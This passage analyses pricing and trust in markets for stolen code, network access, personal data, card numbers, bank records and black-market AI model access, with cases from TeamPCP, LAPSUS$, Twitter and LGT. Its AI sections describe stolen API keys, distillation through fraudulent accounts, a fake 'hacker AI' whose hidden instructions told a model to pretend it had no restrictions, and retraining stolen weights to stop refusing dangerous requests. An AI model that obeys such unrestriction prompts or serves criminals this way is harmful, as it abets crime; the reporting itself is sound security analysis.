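Mistral accepted that thieves had reached some of its code, but did not confirm that TeamPCP had all 450 repositories. It told the news site BleepingComputer that hackers had compromised a system it used to manage code. It said the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion* (2026) also relays this statement. Mistral's own advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), traces the incident to one developer's device and does not mention stolen repositories.

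Mistral's statement affects the price in both directions. Mistral confirmed a break-in, which gave buyers some of the proof that the listing lacked, but it also said that the code was not central, which gave them reason to expect less.

TeamPCP did not advertise any model weights. Without an unreleased model's weights, a buyer could not use Mistral's inference code, the software that runs a finished model, to run that model. The archive's size also suggests that it did not include weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the advertised 5 gigabytes could hold at most 2.5 billion weights, enough for a small model, and only if the archive contained no code.

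The code could still be useful. A rival might learn how Mistral trains and tests its models, though it would risk a lawsuit and have to adapt software written for another company's systems. An attacker could search the code for passwords and flaws. But passwords stop working once the owner changes them, which it has good reason to do as soon as the theft becomes known. This may partly explain the low price and short deadline.

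Australian investigators estimate that TeamPCP's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took at least 300 gigabytes of data (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The Mistral archive would be less than 2% of that. A thief with so much else to sell may prefer a quick sale to a long search for the best buyer.

### The listing of 17 September

Four months later, someone claimed to be selling Mistral's code again. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reports that a listing titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September, and that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

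That likeness has at least three possible explanations. The seller may have had a private copy, either as a member of TeamPCP or as a buyer from the group. If TeamPCP carried out its threat to publish, the seller may have downloaded the files for free and hoped to find a buyer who didn't know they were public. Or the seller may have had no files. Anyone could have copied the archive names from the news coverage in May, so listing them would be very weak evidence that the seller had the files.

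Mistral's denial could be true in all three cases, so it doesn't help to choose between them. It would even be compatible with a separate theft that did not touch Mistral's own systems. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that a thief copied about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. The thief used a former employee's account and an access token linked to the same wave of attacks that hit Mistral.

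The timing is only suggestive. Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August, three weeks before the listing. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that investigators have not ruled out further arrests, so other people may still hold the group's files. A remaining member might have wanted to raise money quickly, a buyer from May might have felt freer to resell once the original sellers were in trouble, or a fraudster might have noticed that TeamPCP was in the news.

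The contents of the files could settle the matter. Code written after May would indicate a new theft, and genuine files missing from every public copy would indicate a private source. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether this was a resale, a recycled leak or a false offer. If someone did pay for exclusivity in May, they saw a competing offer about four months later and had no good way to tell whether TeamPCP had cheated them.

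### GitHub's repositories, offered three times

A second TeamPCP sale began within days of the first. On 19 May GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many programmers store their code, said it was investigating a theft from its internal repositories. The Hacker News reported that TeamPCP was offering them for sale, this time with a minimum price of $50,000. The group wrote that it did not care about extorting GitHub and promised "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end". It said it would leak the files for free if nobody bought them.

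GitHub quickly said that the group's claim of about 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far, which gave buyers better evidence than Mistral had given them. GitHub also replaced its most important passwords and keys, making the files less useful for another break-in.

LAPSUS$, an extortion group known for thefts from large technology companies, then joined the sale, and the price rose to $95,000. Hackread's *GitHub Breach* (2026) gives $95,000 as the initial price, probably by mistake, because The Hacker News quotes the earlier offer and treats the joint sale as an update. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* also reports that the price rose when the sale moved from a forum to the LAPSUS$ site.

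The need to share the money between two groups explains the higher price more simply than strong demand does. If they split $95,000 equally, each would get $47,500, slightly less than the minimum TeamPCP had set when selling alone. TeamPCP may have accepted this because LAPSUS$ was better known and could reach more buyers.

The files were for sale again on 13 June, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. LAPSUS$ was still looking for a private bidder and threatening to publish everything if none came forward. This was at least the third offer of the same files, and a lack of buyers at $95,000 fits the dates better than the explanation from the site, a minor trade publication. The site suggests that the group had spent the time since the theft sorting and valuing the repositories, which would explain a late first listing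 but not repeated offers.

Accounts of the case disagree on whether the thieves sold the data or published it. Some of the confusion may come from the word "leaked", since The Hacker News wrote of "the leaked repositories" in May while describing a sale in which a leak was only a threat. The June listing is the best evidence that neither had happened by then, because the sellers could not have threatened to publish files they had already published, and advertising files they had sold exclusively would have publicly broken their promise to the buyer. They could still have secretly taken one buyer's money and kept advertising, but neither a continued listing nor its disappearance is evidence of a sale.

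### What a promise to shred is worth

TeamPCP's promise to shred its copy goes further than the usual promise to sell only once, because a seller that has deleted the file can't sell it again. But a dishonest seller can make the same promise, since nobody can prove a deletion.

The wording also covered only the group's own copy. Once LAPSUS$ joined the sale, a buyer had to worry about the copies held by both groups and any that their members might have saved. Someone else could also steal the files from the sellers. CPO Magazine reports that a rival group, PCPJack, attacked TeamPCP and stole some of its internal tools. There is no sign that PCPJack took the GitHub or Mistral code, but TeamPCP could not have promised that it hadn't.

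TeamPCP also wrote in the same post that it would probably retire soon, which is another reason for doubt. A group about to retire has little incentive to protect its reputation, and reputation is the only guarantee an anonymous seller can offer. TeamPCP may have mentioned retirement to make buyers hurry, but doing so weakened that guarantee.

In an earlier sale of source code, the demand for exclusivity reportedly came from the buyer. In February 2021 hackers stole code from CD Projekt, the Polish company behind the video games *The Witcher 3* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. The company refused to pay a ransom, and the thieves auctioned the code on a forum with a starting price of $1 million and a buy-it-now price of $7 million. The intelligence firm KELA then reported that the sellers had closed the auction, saying they had accepted an offer from outside the forum on condition that they not distribute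 the code further.

The only evidence that this buyer existed is the sellers' own claim. If nobody had bid, inventing a private offer would have given them an excuse to end the auction and made their next one look more promising. If the buyer was real, the condition did not hold for long. In June 2021, CD Projekt said that internal data from the theft was circulating on the internet. In April 2024, BleepingComputer reported that the operator of HelloKitty, the ransomware used against CD Projekt, had released passwords to leaked archives of the company's source code. Other programmers used the code to build a working version of *The Witcher 3*.

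The passwords show that someone on the thieves' side could still open the archives three years after the supposed exclusive sale, but they don't show who first put the archives online. The thieves may have broken their promise, the buyer may have passed the files on, or there may never have been a buyer.

| Owner of the code | Price | Promise to the buyer | If nobody bought | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
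| CD Projekt, February 2021 | From $1 million; $7 million to buy at once | No further distribution, reportedly at the buyer's demand | The thieves had threatened to sell or leak the code | Data circulating online by June 2021 |
| Mistral, May 2026 | $25,000, negotiable | One buyer | Free release after a week | Similar code on offer in September |
| GitHub, May 2026 | At least $50,000, then $95,000 | One buyer; the seller's copy "shredded" | Free release, no date given | On offer again on 13 June |

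These are all asking prices, and no one has shown that any buyer paid either $1 million or $25,000. The gap between the two prices may reflect the sellers' hopes more than the code itself.

### Why a threat of free release can lower the price

A seller who threatens to publish a file wants buyers to hurry, but whether they do depends on what they would lose if everyone had it. Suppose the only possible buyer believes the promise of exclusivity. If an unsold file would stay secret, the buyer will pay up to what the file is worth to a sole holder. If the seller would publish it instead, the buyer can wait and get a shared copy for free, so will pay at most the difference in value between an exclusive copy and a shared one. The invented figures below show how this affects three kinds of buyer.

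| Possible buyer | Value as the only buyer | Value once everyone has it | Most it would pay if an unsold file stayed secret | Most it would pay if an unsold file became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Attacker looking for flaws | $40,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 |
| Owner of the code | $0 | −$200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The collector, an independent buyer, has no reason to pay. The attacker still wants the file but pays a little less, because the free copy is now an alternative. Only the owner will pay more because of the threat. It gains nothing from another copy but would be harmed by publication, so, like the fearful buyers in the auction model, it pays to keep the file from others. In practice it would offer well under $200,000, because it could not be sure that the thieves had deleted anything.

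The threat therefore makes sense in the Mistral offer, which invited the company to buy, but less sense in the GitHub sale if TeamPCP really did not care about extorting GitHub. Daily Security Review interprets the June version as indirect pressure on GitHub to deal with the sellers. That seems right, since a group can say it isn't asking for a ransom and still hope the victim will contact it.

Rivalry can make other buyers hurry too. An attacker who hopes to be the only outsider with GitHub's code has to buy it before another attacker does and before it is published. The attacker in the table would lose a $35,000 advantage by waiting too long. But rivalry has this effect only if the buyer thinks others are interested, and the threat to publish suggests that they are not.

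A seller who publishes a file for free can no longer earn anything from selling it. If TeamPCP had thought it had an even chance of selling Mistral's code for $25,000 in the following month, keeping the code private would have been worth about $12,500. A group that would really give that up after a week must either expect much less from later buyers or gain something else from publication, such as attention or a reputation for carrying out its threats. A buyer who believes the threat to publish should therefore suspect that demand is weak, wait until the last day and make a low offer, while a buyer who doesn't believe it has no deadline.

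A group that says it is about to retire also has less use for a reputation for carrying out threats. TeamPCP could still have published the GitHub files out of spite or for fun, and would have lost little by doing so if nobody wanted to buy them. Its offer set no release date, so buyers could never say that a deadline had passed. But they could see that the files were still for sale on 13 June, more than three weeks after the first threat, and that the sellers were repeating the threat.

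## Hacked network access and stolen data: when buyers get in each other's way

GitHub's stolen code was as readable in June as in May, no matter how many people had it. Access to a hacked company network is easier to lose. It may be just an employee's user name and password, which stop working for every buyer once the company changes the password.

Criminals known as initial access brokers sell such ways into networks to other criminals, who use them to steal files or install ransomware. The security company ZeroFox names Akira, Black Basta and Conti among the ransomware operations that have bought access, which saves them the time and effort of breaking in.

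### Two intruders in one network

Suppose a ransomware group has a 10% chance of getting $1 million from a company if no other group is in the network. Access is then worth $100,000 to the group. If a rival buys the same login, the company is unlikely to pay twice, and the first attack will prompt it to disconnect machines and change passwords before the other group is ready. Two groups also leave more traces than one. If the chance that one of them gets the $1 million falls to 8%, split equally between them, each can expect $40,000, so a broker who openly sells to both earns at most $80,000.

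The broker therefore does better by promising to sell only once, if the buyer believes the promise. But after collecting the first $100,000, the broker could still get $40,000 by selling the second group a shared login, or $100,000 by making that group the same promise.

Unlike most buyers of stolen files, the first group needs the promise to hold only until it attacks. If it attacks within a week, a second sale the following week does it no harm. But attacking quickly leaves it less time to find the company's most sensitive files.

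The buyer could also try to lock everyone else out by changing the password. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio rejected this idea for stolen bank logins because most financial accounts are set up to email the customer automatically when the password changes. Changing an employee's password is also risky, since the employee will soon ask the IT department why the old one no longer works.

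It is unclear how often brokers sell the same access twice. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers* (2025) asks readers to imagine that someone has already sold access to their network "to several attackers", but this is a rhetorical question in an advertisement. Even finding two gangs in one network would not prove a double sale, because both could have guessed the same weak password.

### What brokers ask for access

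Estimates of the average asking price range from $671 to more than $100,000. Rapid7 (2025) studied six months of offers on three criminal forums and found that 71% included privileged access, which gives an intruder more control than an ordinary user has. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that the average base price in that sample, from the second half of 2024, was just over $2,700 and that 39% of the offers were between $500 and $1,000.

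A year later, Rapid7 looked at 530 sale threads on five forums and found an average base price of $113,275, about 40 times the earlier figure. SOC Prime's *Initial Access Brokers Now Target High-Value Victims and Charge Premium Rates* (2026) interprets this as a shift towards larger companies and higher privileges. That may be part of the explanation, but the sample also changed, with 429 of the 530 threads coming from two forums Rapid7 had just added. A few expensive offers can also raise an average a lot. If 500 sellers had asked for $2,700 each and the other 30 for about $2 million each, the average would have been the same.

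The lowest figure comes from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, which put the average offer on dark web markets in 2025 at about $671, according to the security training organisation SANS. SANS discusses "premium" access to large enterprises separately, so Chainalysis and Rapid7 may largely have been counting different kinds of victim. The companies in Rapid7's later sample had an average annual revenue of $3.2 billion, although that figure came from the brokers, who had looked it up online and had an incentive to choose a high one.

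None of these figures shows what buyers paid, and the best offers may never appear on a forum. ZeroFox saw fewer public listings in early 2026 than a year before and thought the market had probably matured rather than shrunk. If brokers now offer their most valuable access directly to customers they know, the public averages are a poor guide to its price.

### What escrow and reputation can check

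With escrow, the buyer of a login can check that it opens the right network before a third party, such as a forum administrator, pays the broker. But the broker still knows the password and can sell it again. Keeping the money in escrow until after the attack would help, because the broker would risk losing it by letting in a rival. But the buyer could falsely claim that a rival had spoiled the attack. The third party would struggle to settle the dispute, since even a real rival might have got in without the broker's help.

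Reputation has similar limits. The markets that Herley and Florêncio describe were public chat channels, where sellers posted samples to prove themselves and buyers reported cheats, known as rippers. A ripper could return under a new name. An honest sale improved a seller's reputation only with the buyer involved, and rippers could profit by spreading lies about honest sellers. One channel's administrators may have cheated too. Its commands for checking a card's validity and credit limit did not work as advertised and may have been a trick to collect users' card numbers.

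Herley and Florêncio compare the effect of rippers to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a working card number lets a buyer steal $35 on average but sells for only $3.50, and buyers insist on doubling their money. These figures are consistent if 80% of the cards on offer are worthless. A buyer who spends $350 on 100 numbers gets 20 that work and steals $700 with them. Of the $350, rippers receive $280 and honest thieves $70. The 80% is only an illustration, since none of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

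The example doesn't cover a seller who delivers a working number to ten people, who would then race to empty the same account. Herley and Florêncio recognised this danger too. They wrote that a buyer needs "exclusive access to the information" and that nothing prevents the seller from selling it many times.

They expected serious criminals to avoid the tax by working in gangs or dealing repeatedly with partners who had already delivered, leaving the open channels to beginners, cheats and people with goods they could not use themselves. This would also explain why brokers might prefer private customers. A regular partner who secretly sells the same goods twice risks losing future business, but only if the other side finds out.

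Herley and Florêncio also warned against treating advertised prices as income. The security company Symantec had added up $163 million in asking prices for stolen cards and estimated that the cards could be worth $5.3 billion to criminals. Herley and Florêncio calculated that if a quarter of the cards sold and buyers doubled their money, the fraud would come to about $82 million. They added that sellers who ask too much and sell the least affect an average price the most, which applies equally to Rapid7's $113,275.

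### Twitter's user data, from $200,000 to $2

Personal data can stay useful longer than a login, because people rarely change their email address or phone number after a leak. From June 2021 to January 2022, a flaw in Twitter's software let anyone find out which account an email address or phone number belonged to. Several people used the flaw to build lists of users.

| Date | Data on offer | Asking price |
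|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 5.4 million users | At least $30,000 |
| September and November 2022 | The same 5.4 million | Free |
| December 2022 | 400 million users, according to the seller | $200,000 for an exclusive sale, or $60,000 per copy |
| 4 January 2023 | More than 200 million users | About $2 |

The smaller list came first. *Twitter hacker touting the data of over 5.4 million users* (Hearing, 2022) reports the $30,000 offer, and *Data from 400 million Twitter accounts is at risk of being sold* (Tech Wire Asia, 2022) describes how the complete list became public within months. Anyone considering buying the larger list in December had therefore just seen that such a list could soon become public.

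Ducklin confirms both December prices in *Twitter data of “+400 million unique users” up for sale*. The exclusive price was a little more than three times the price of a copy, similar to the ratio between Toropov's prices for exploits. At these prices, a seller who expected four or more customers would have earned more from copies.

The seller may have had Twitter itself in mind as the exclusive buyer, since they told the company in the advertisement that buying the data was its best way to avoid a $276 million privacy fine. Ducklin found this unconvincing, because the theft was already public and paying would not have made Twitter compliant. The promise of exclusivity was also weak. According to BGR, the seller told a reporter that they would delete the data after an exclusive sale, but the advertisement Ducklin saw promised only to remove the post and not to sell the data again.

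The seller's claim that the data was "completely private" was doubtful from the start. In November, Dissent (2022) noted in *5.4 million Twitter users' stolen data leaked online* that a security researcher had revealed another large collection of data obtained through the same flaw. Even an honest seller could not have stopped the owners of such collections from publishing them.

*Data Leak Exposes Email Addresses of Over 200 Million Twitter Users* (Constantinescu, 2023) reports that a forum member then published more than 200 million profiles for eight forum credits, worth about $2. According to *What Twitter's 200 million email leak really means* (Dissent, 2023), researchers thought this was probably the 400 million set without its duplicates. It is not publicly known whether anyone had bought the data at either December price. The original seller could have given up, a buyer could have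 passed on a copy, or someone else could have collected the same information.

A buyer who had paid $60,000 would have lost income from using the list, as well as the chance to resell it. Herley and Florêncio point out that a list of email addresses brings in less if other fraudsters have sent similar messages to the same people that week. People who have just seen three fake warnings about their account are less likely to fall for a fourth. But one buyer's use doesn't make the list worthless to another, because with 200 million people on it, two fraudsters may mostly write to different ones.

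Even an exclusive copy may have been a poor investment. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and made 28 sales, for a total of $2,731.88. At that rate, emailing 200 million people once would bring in about $1,560. Messages that mention someone's real Twitter account should be more convincing than ordinary spam, but they would have to earn almost 40 times as much to recover $60,000 in one mailing.

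### How stolen payment cards lose value

The leaked database of a large online shop for stolen payment cards provides better evidence of what buyers actually pay. *Swiped*, by Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, analyses the shop's records from January 2015 to January 2019. The shop listed more than 19 million cards and took in almost $104 million before refunds.

The shop sold each card only once, so buyers could be confident that nobody had already used it for fraud. Unlike a thief with a single file to sell, it depended on repeat customers, who accounted for at least 90% of its sales. It also gave its most loyal customers a few hours of exclusive access to new cards. But it couldn't guarantee that the thieves who supplied the cards hadn't also sold them elsewhere.

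Buyers could pay 50 cents to test a card immediately after buying it, and for many cards the shop automatically refunded the price if the bank declined the test. This solved part of the inspection problem, but refunds came to $33.5 million, or 34% of sales of magnetic-stripe data, which criminals use to make counterfeit cards.

The median price of magnetic-stripe data fell 84%, from $18.48 when new to $2.91 after 20 weeks or more. This overstates how much a typical card lost in value, because customers tended to buy the more expensive cards first, leaving an old stock that included many cards nobody had wanted when they were new.

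Resale of the same card within the shop cannot explain the decline. The shop's operators blamed banks' fraud detection. When several customers report fraud, a bank can look for a merchant where all of them paid, and then watch or block every other card used there. Aliapoulios and colleagues could not verify this explanation, but it fits their finding that the price of card details for online shopping, which often have no such merchant in common, did not fall in the same way.

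If the operators were right, buyers harmed each other even though no two had the same card. Someone who used a card from a hacked petrol station helped the bank identify the station, which ruined the cards that other customers had bought from the same theft. To avoid this, a buyer would have had to buy the whole batch, typically several hundred cards.

The records also support the doubts about advertised prices. Customers bought only 40% of the magnetic-stripe cards and paid on average 25% less than the original list price. If the unsold cards had similar list prices, the shop's income after refunds was about 20% of the total list price, so an outsider adding up the prices on its website would have overestimated its income about fivefold.

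The leak then undermined the promise that each card would be sold only once, because whoever took the database had a record of the cards that customers thought they alone had bought. By the time the researchers received a copy, banks and card networks had also learned which accounts were affected.

### Liechtenstein bank data sold to several governments

Tax authorities can buy the same stolen bank data with almost no harm to each other. Germany can tax a German with a secret account in Liechtenstein, but not a Briton with one, so it loses little if Britain buys the data too.

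Heinrich Kieber helped digitise client records at a trust company belonging to LGT, the bank of Liechtenstein's princely family, and stole copies in 2002. According to a profile in the German magazine *Capital*, he wrote to the prince in January 2003, threatening to give the data to the German and American authorities. LGT then paid for his lawyer and an apartment, and he returned four storage devices. WealthBriefingAsia's *German Tax Evaders Targeted as Government Pays for Liechtenstein Bank Data* reports that the bank thought it had everything back until 2007. But Kieber had kept copies, and Germany had already bought the data in 2006, according to a court judgment published by BAILII.

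| Government | Payment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €4 million to €5 million | The government confirmed the purchase, but accounts of the sum differ |
| United Kingdom | Reportedly £100,000 | The tax authority confirmed paying an informant, and the press reported the sum |
| United States | None confirmed | Kieber's lawyer was seeking a reward |

Sources differ only slightly on the German price. The Independent reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had admitted paying €4 million, and Lexploria, a legal database, reproduces a court's account that government spokespeople confirmed about that sum in February 2008. Katz and Gallu (2008), in *Kieber Sale of Liechtenstein Data Triggers Backlash*, quote the government as saying it paid up to €5 million. For Britain, News Sniffer's *Liechtenstein in data theft probe* preserves a news report of the tax authority's confirmation,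 but the figure of £100,000 for details of about 100 people comes from media reports cited by DW. Blitz Quotidiano wrote that Kieber had sold the data to Germany and 12 other countries, but the other sales remain unconfirmed.

*Taxman rakes in hundreds of millions thanks to stolen bank data* (Dissent, 2010) reports that voluntary disclosures by tax evaders had brought in €626 million, more than 100 times what Germany paid for the data, by April 2010, when prosecutors had finished fewer than half of their cases. The finance minister called the purchase the best deal of his life.

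Sharing the data did not threaten this income. On 25 February 2008, eleven days after the first German raids, Germany offered the information to any government that wanted it (Benoit and Wiesmann 2008), and DW reported that Germany would not charge for it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008) reports that the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Spain and Australia all announced action the next day. A car maker that had bought a competitor's designs would be unlikely to offer them to the rest of the industry.

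Germany probably cared about other buyers before its raids, because a British investigation in 2007 could have prompted German account holders to move their money or destroy documents. After the raids, publicity became useful, since people who feared they were on the list had a reason to confess before investigators reached them. A buyer of a stolen exploit cannot benefit in this way from announcing the purchase.

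Germany's willingness to give the data away undercut Kieber, because a government that could get it from Berlin had no need to pay him. If he had given Germany only the names of its own taxpayers, it would have had no data on other countries' taxpayers to pass on. The Senate investigators estimated that the data covered about 1,400 people, of whom 600 to 700 were German.

But the German purchase may also have helped the informant find another customer. DW cites a report that Britain had refused to pay him two years earlier and changed its mind after Germany bought similar data. Germany's payment and raids were better evidence that the data was genuine than anything an anonymous seller could have shown the British.

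The American reward would have dealt with the inspection problem differently. Katz and Gallu report that US law let informants collect 30% of any taxes recovered with their help, so the two sides would not have had to agree in advance on what the data was worth. Like the inventor in Anton and Yao's blackmail model, Kieber would have received a share of what the buyer earned. Because the buyer was a government paying under its own law, he could hire a Washington lawyer to collect his share.

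## Selling use instead of the file: the black market in AI model access

A thief who can't count on a legal reward like the one Kieber sought can keep the stolen file, sell only what it produces, and earn money each time someone uses it.

Suppose a thief has stolen a translation program that 500 small firms would each pay $40 a month to use, and that running it costs $15 a month per firm. Having the file for a year is then worth $300 to each firm. But because the firms can resell it, the thief can count on little more than one payment of $300. If the thief instead runs the program on a server and charges each firm $40 a month, the profit is $12,500 a month. The firms receive only translations of their own documents, which are of little use to anyone else, so they have little to resell.

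Although the program is a non-rival good, the computing power that runs it is rival, because a chip processing one customer's document can't process another's at the same time. A thief who sells access can cut off a customer who stops paying or shares a password. The customer can try the service for a month before paying for more, which eases the inspection problem.

### Why Coase recommended renting

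Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that if one seller owned the whole supply of a good that never wears out, its price would fall to the competitive level even with no competitors. His example was a single owner of all the land in the United States. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains why the price would fall.

Suppose ten buyers would each pay $100 for a plot of land and ten others would pay $40. If the owner had to choose one price forever, $100 would be best, because it would bring in $1,000, while selling to all twenty at $40 would bring in $800. But once the first ten have bought, the owner can earn another $400 by cutting the price to $40. The first ten foresee this and wait. If the owner can change the price quickly, nobody will pay much more than $40, and the owner ends up with about $800.

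Coase's solution was to rent out the land. If the same buyers would pay $10 and $4 a year for ten years, a rent of $10 brings in $100 a year and a rent of $4 brings in $80. The owner has no reason to cut the rent later, because the tenants who now pay $10 would pay the lower rent too. Coase also suggested making the good less durable. A money-back guarantee could also work, but few buyers would expect an anonymous thief to honour one.

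A thief who sells copies is also tempted to cut the price later, so buyers likewise have a reason to wait. People who waited for the Shadow Brokers' tools got them for free.

The comparison with Coase's land fails when buyers resell, because a buyer can resell a file and still keep it, which is impossible with a plot of land. If all twenty buyers valued a plot at $100, Coase's owner could sell every plot at that price, but the price of a file they valued equally would still collapse, as in the resale model.

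Renting out the file would not help, because a customer could keep a copy. The thief has to run the file and send customers only the results. Even then, if the file is an AI model, a developer can use its answers to train another model to imitate it. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, the AI company Anthropic detected more than 16 million exchanges between 24,000 fraudulent accounts and its Claude models, and accused three Chinese companies of using the answers in this way. An imitation takes work and may be worse than the original, but the imitator can then copy it freely.

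### Who supplies the access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell use of their best models instead of the files. They keep the weights on their own servers and charge for each token, a short piece of text that goes into or comes out of the model. A secret key identifies a customer's programs. Black-market sellers use accounts and keys to sell access to these models without having the weights.

According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many resellers use stolen access keys because nobody can make money by buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount. AI providers often set no spending limit and send the bill later, which gives the thief time to use the key. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, attackers had connected an exposed key to a resale service within minutes.

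Thieves also look for companies' own AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that found such servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports roughly 35,000 attack sessions in the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026.

Other resellers get access without breaking into anything. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that, according to the security company Okta, some sellers pool the free credits that AI and cloud companies give new customers. Others resell unused allowances or split one subscription among several people. Many of their customers are in China, where the leading American models are not officially available.

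State-linked hackers use similar methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group linked to China that tried to register premium accounts automatically, and another that used tools for combining many accounts into one service.

As in the trade in network access, some criminals now specialise. Some steal access, while "LLM Mixers" combine it and resell it to other criminals, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as summarised in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

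### Discounts, replacements and the size of the trade

Okta found a service that sold access for 5% to 15% of the official price, and ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that Chinese users can usually buy tokens for 10% of the official price. *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙's account of a Financial Times interview with Google's John Hultquist, reports that Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

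AI companies look for abuse and block the accounts they catch. Hultquist said some sellers therefore promise free replacements. This promise is easier to believe than a promise of exclusivity, because customers notice at once if their access stops and the seller does nothing. A seller who wants them to pay again next month also has a reason to replace the account.

Nobody has published a reliable total for the trade, but some victims' bills are known. Muncaster reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes half a million requests in eight hours and a bill of almost $1 million, while the sellers charged $60 for unlimited access. Unit 42 says a resale service can make tens of millions of requests a day.

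The sellers earn much less than these bills suggest. If customers use $1 million worth of tokens at official prices, a reseller who charges 10% of those prices takes in $100,000, and one who charges 3% takes in $30,000. Unlimited access for a flat fee may bring in even less.

Most customers are probably independent buyers, but those sharing a stolen key can still affect each other's access, because heavy use makes the victim more likely to notice and cancel the key.

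The trade shows that people want to use leading models cheaply, but it gives no direct evidence of what anyone would pay for stolen weights. Sellers of stolen access can charge so little because someone else pays for the computing power. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the security company Symantec as saying that running a model "always costs someone money". A buyer of stolen weights would have to pay for the computing power or find another victim to pay for it.

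### How buyers of AI services are cheated

Some of the access on sale is not what the seller claims. A study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia found sellers charging $60 to $700 for ordinary language models advertised as unrestricted AI for hackers. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the analysts examined the leaked source code of one such service. It ran on an open-weight model from Mistral and based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. Hidden instructions told the model to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertisements also promised automatic scanning for ways into a network and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

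More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid. If each paid once, at a price within the study's range, the operator took in between $12,000 and $140,000 for access to a model that anyone could download. It is unclear whether the rest noticed the deception, found the price too high or were only curious. A beginner, the kind of customer Herley and Florêncio expected to find in open criminal markets, would have had trouble telling a confidently worded summary of public articles from real expertise.

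A trial doesn't fully protect customers either, because a seller can let them test a good model and switch to a cheaper one later. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for such substitutions in "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access to well-known models without revealing how they get it. They found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in detail.

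In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, sending a model carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed this test and 3 more differed substantially from the official model. A technical fault can also make answers worse, but substitution is the likelier explanation where the answers matched those of a different, specific model. A fingerprint is still only probable evidence of which model produced the answers.

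Few customers can repeat these tests, especially in countries where the official service is not available for comparison. They are also unlikely to get their money back. The operators of 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the services later shut down.

Resellers can also profit from their customers' questions, which all pass through the reseller's server. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that resellers record these questions and sell them, partly as training material for other models. The records are copyable files too, so a programmer who pastes a company's secret code into a cheap AI service cannot know how many people will buy it.

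### What it would cost to serve stolen weights

A thief who had a frontier model's weights could sell access to the real model without relying on stolen keys, but would have to run it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that this would not make money, because even a state such as Russia has too few of the chips needed to compete with OpenAI on price. A large provider can keep its chips busy by processing many customers' requests together, while a small one pays for its chips even when they are idle.

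The thief would also have to compete with people who resell stolen access. The invented figures below, per million tokens, show how hard that could be. They leave out other costs, such as obtaining keys or stealing the weights.

| Seller | Price | Computing cost to the seller | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| Reseller of stolen access | $1 | $0, because the victim pays | $1 |
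| Thief serving the weights at the reseller's price | $1 | $6 | −$5 |
| Thief serving the weights at a higher price | $8 | $6 | $2 |

At $8, the thief would earn something from each customer, but customers would have to trust a criminal to save only 20%. Those looking for a bargain would do better with the reseller.

The thief could avoid the computing cost by using someone else's machines. Hultquist said some criminals and state-backed groups already break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. This is harder with a frontier model than with a small one, because a frontier model may need many powerful chips working together, and few companies leave those unwatched. The servers' owner could also find the weights and keep a copy.

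Lawful competition would limit the price too. If the stolen model was not yet on sale, the thief might briefly offer something that nobody else had. Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. That seems plausible if the model is nearly ready, but less so if the developer is holding it back because it is dangerous. Buyers could also turn to open-weight models. Kommersant reports an estimate that these match closed models on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months, so a thief's lead over them might not last long.

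The thief could still attract customers whom lawful providers turn away. With the weights, the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and could promise not to report anyone. People planning serious crimes might pay well above the official price for that. But they would have to send their plans to an anonymous seller's server, and a customer with enough money and skill might insist on having the file instead.

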